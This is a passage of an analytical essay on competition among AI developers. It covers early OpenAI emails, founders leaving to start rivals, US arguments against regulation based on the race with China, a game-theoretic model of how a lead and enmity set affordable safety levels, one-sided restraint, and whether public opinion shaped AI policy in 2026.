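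The emails show how such suspicions can speed up a race. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that it wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000–200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk put DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" within two or three years at more than 10% and called for a high sense of urgency. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, a rule that will make a developer hurry even when its rivals are slow.

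The emails from this period are better evidence that distrust increased speed and spending than that it increased the risk of a disaster. They don't show OpenAI cutting back on safety to keep up, and Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Distrust later divided OpenAI's own founders. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk left the board in 2018 after a power struggle. He later started xAI. Dario Amodei was a team lead for AI safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. Ilya Sutskever, also a founder of OpenAI, later started Safe Superintelligence. Whatever their reasons for leaving, OpenAI was set up as a counterweight to Google, and people who left it have created at least three more competitors.

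In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. But the model can't be used to test Amodei's "Race to the Top", because all its teams follow the same rule.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. He said he would appeal. OpenAI had argued throughout that he wanted to help xAI. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press the trial was a reminder of how far AI's future depends on a few powerful people "and their personal rivalries". But four months later Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so rivals who have long been hostile to each other can agree, at least in public, when they think the danger is close.

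It is easier to agree in public than to slow down. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt their companies were "trapped in a race". If they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place, and if they continued, they might take part in enormous harm (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)).

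### The race with China as an argument against rules

In American politics, the wish to beat China has become an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, collects examples. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in 2025, but it didn't become law. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

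Officials gave the same answer when company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Trump said that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were raising concerns about things that wouldn't happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, though he also wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

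Abiri argues that giving up regulation to win the race makes sense only if three assumptions hold: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. On the third, he warns that deregulation would make it easier for everyone, including a country's enemies, to launch cyberattacks and develop biological weapons.

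Abiri's first point is strong for today's AI but weaker for AGI, because past gaps between chatbots can't show whether a lead would last once AI improves itself. The evidence on innovation is also indirect because much of the research concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges. A car maker can sell cars while it develops a cleaner engine, but a rule that holds back an AI model until it passes a safety test delays the product itself. The third argument doesn't depend on the first two, because a dangerous model can cause harm wherever its developer is based.

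China may not be racing toward the same goal as the United States. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that it may lag in computing power for about ten years and tries to keep its models within a year or two of American ones by smuggling chips and stealing American advances. If China is following this strategy, faster American progress gives it more to copy, and better security might protect the American lead with fewer downsides than weaker safety rules would.

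Armstrong and colleagues' model also shows when a lead makes caution affordable. Suppose that everyone knows the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning would be worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The follower gives up if the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the leader can afford a safety level of

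$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

again with a maximum of 1. The paper gives both teams the same enmity, but the $e$ in this calculation is the follower's. Halving it does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

Amodei wants to deny China chips so that democracies can slow down without losing their lead, but this could reduce safety if it also raises China's enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, the United States can choose a safety level of 0.4. If export controls widen the lead to 0.3 but convince China that defeat would be a disaster, raising its enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Nobody knows the real numbers, but most respondents in Tsinghua University's survey already believed that the United States wanted to contain China.

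### What happens if only one side holds back?

The usual reply to calls for restraint is that a developer who slows down alone lets someone less careful take the lead. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to experts, this is why staff at the leading companies want government-backed rules that bind everyone at once.

The two-team example partly supports this reply. At full enmity both teams choose a safety level of 0.25. If one of them switches to total safety and the other doesn't notice, the risk of disaster stays at 75%, because the careful team can't win. Its best possible score ($0.5 - 1 = -0.5$) is below its rival's worst ($0 - 0.25 = -0.25$).

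But if the rival knows about the switch and is sure it's permanent, it can be more careful too. If it chooses a safety level $s$ between 0.5 and 1, its chance of winning is $1 - 2(s - 0.5)^2$. It does best at about $s = 0.774$, where it wins 85% of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to $0.85 \times 0.226 \approx 0.19$. The careful team also does slightly better by its own scoring than it did in the race (0.15 compared with 0.125). If both teams committed to total safety, the risk would be zero and each would score 0.5.

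In this example, restraint by one side helps a great deal, but only if the other side can see it, believes in it, and fears a disaster as much as the careful team does. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would take the lead. Gan expects less from restraint by a single company. When one company adopts the slower pace, its competitors slow only part of the way, and the industry's risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

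Amodei calls outside inspection the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and adds that banks already work alongside embedded supervisors. But inspectors at American companies can't check what happens in China. Amodei proposes starting with the easiest international agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Joint testing of models would be harder, a limit on the speed of self-improvement harder still, and a general slowdown the hardest. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford considers the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

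China's position is less clear than American politicians often suggest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NPR that Beijing has an interest in AI safety and most fears a Chinese model attacking critical Chinese systems. But Ruwitch (2026) also notes in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* that Beijing sees itself as the underdog. If it reacts like the players who fell behind in the experiment, it could be less willing to slow down.

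### Does public opinion change policy?

The preferences in these models are those of the developers and governments that are racing. The public's preferences make a race more or less dangerous only if they influence what those developers and governments decide. So far, the federal government hasn't done what most respondents choose in trade-off polls.

Its main response to the AI failures of 2026 was September's voluntary accord with six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation, and Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits could lower the risk if they led companies to put more effort into safety, but even making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would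 lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%.

One reason for the gap may be that voters who dislike the government's policy have no obvious alternative. In the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better at handling it. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so the president's own voters put less pressure on him (Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

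AI became an issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, mainly through data centres, which candidates in both parties faced pressure to oppose. People may vote against data centres because of the noise or the electricity bills rather than any objection to superintelligence, but those votes could still slow AI down. Wachter suggests that governments could slow it deliberately by limiting companies' access to electricity and water.

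Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence had not become law by early December, despite the 68% support in Data for Progress's poll. Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries urged immediate action. These calls show that some politicians share the public's caution, but their party was in the minority, so the calls are not evidence that this caution has changed the law.

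Company leaders appear to have responded more to events than to polls. Both reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind concern what AI systems had recently done, and he mentions the public mainly as people who need more time to deliberate. Polls had already found majorities in favor of caution in 2023, three years before these leaders called for a slowdown.

Public concern may nevertheless have made it easier for them to speak out, and for Trump to sign even a voluntary accord barely two weeks after dismissing their warnings. The order of events doesn't show whether it did. Politicians can also choose which polls to listen to. Those who want to race can quote polls on the importance of American leadership, while those who want stricter rules can quote polls that weigh safety against speed.
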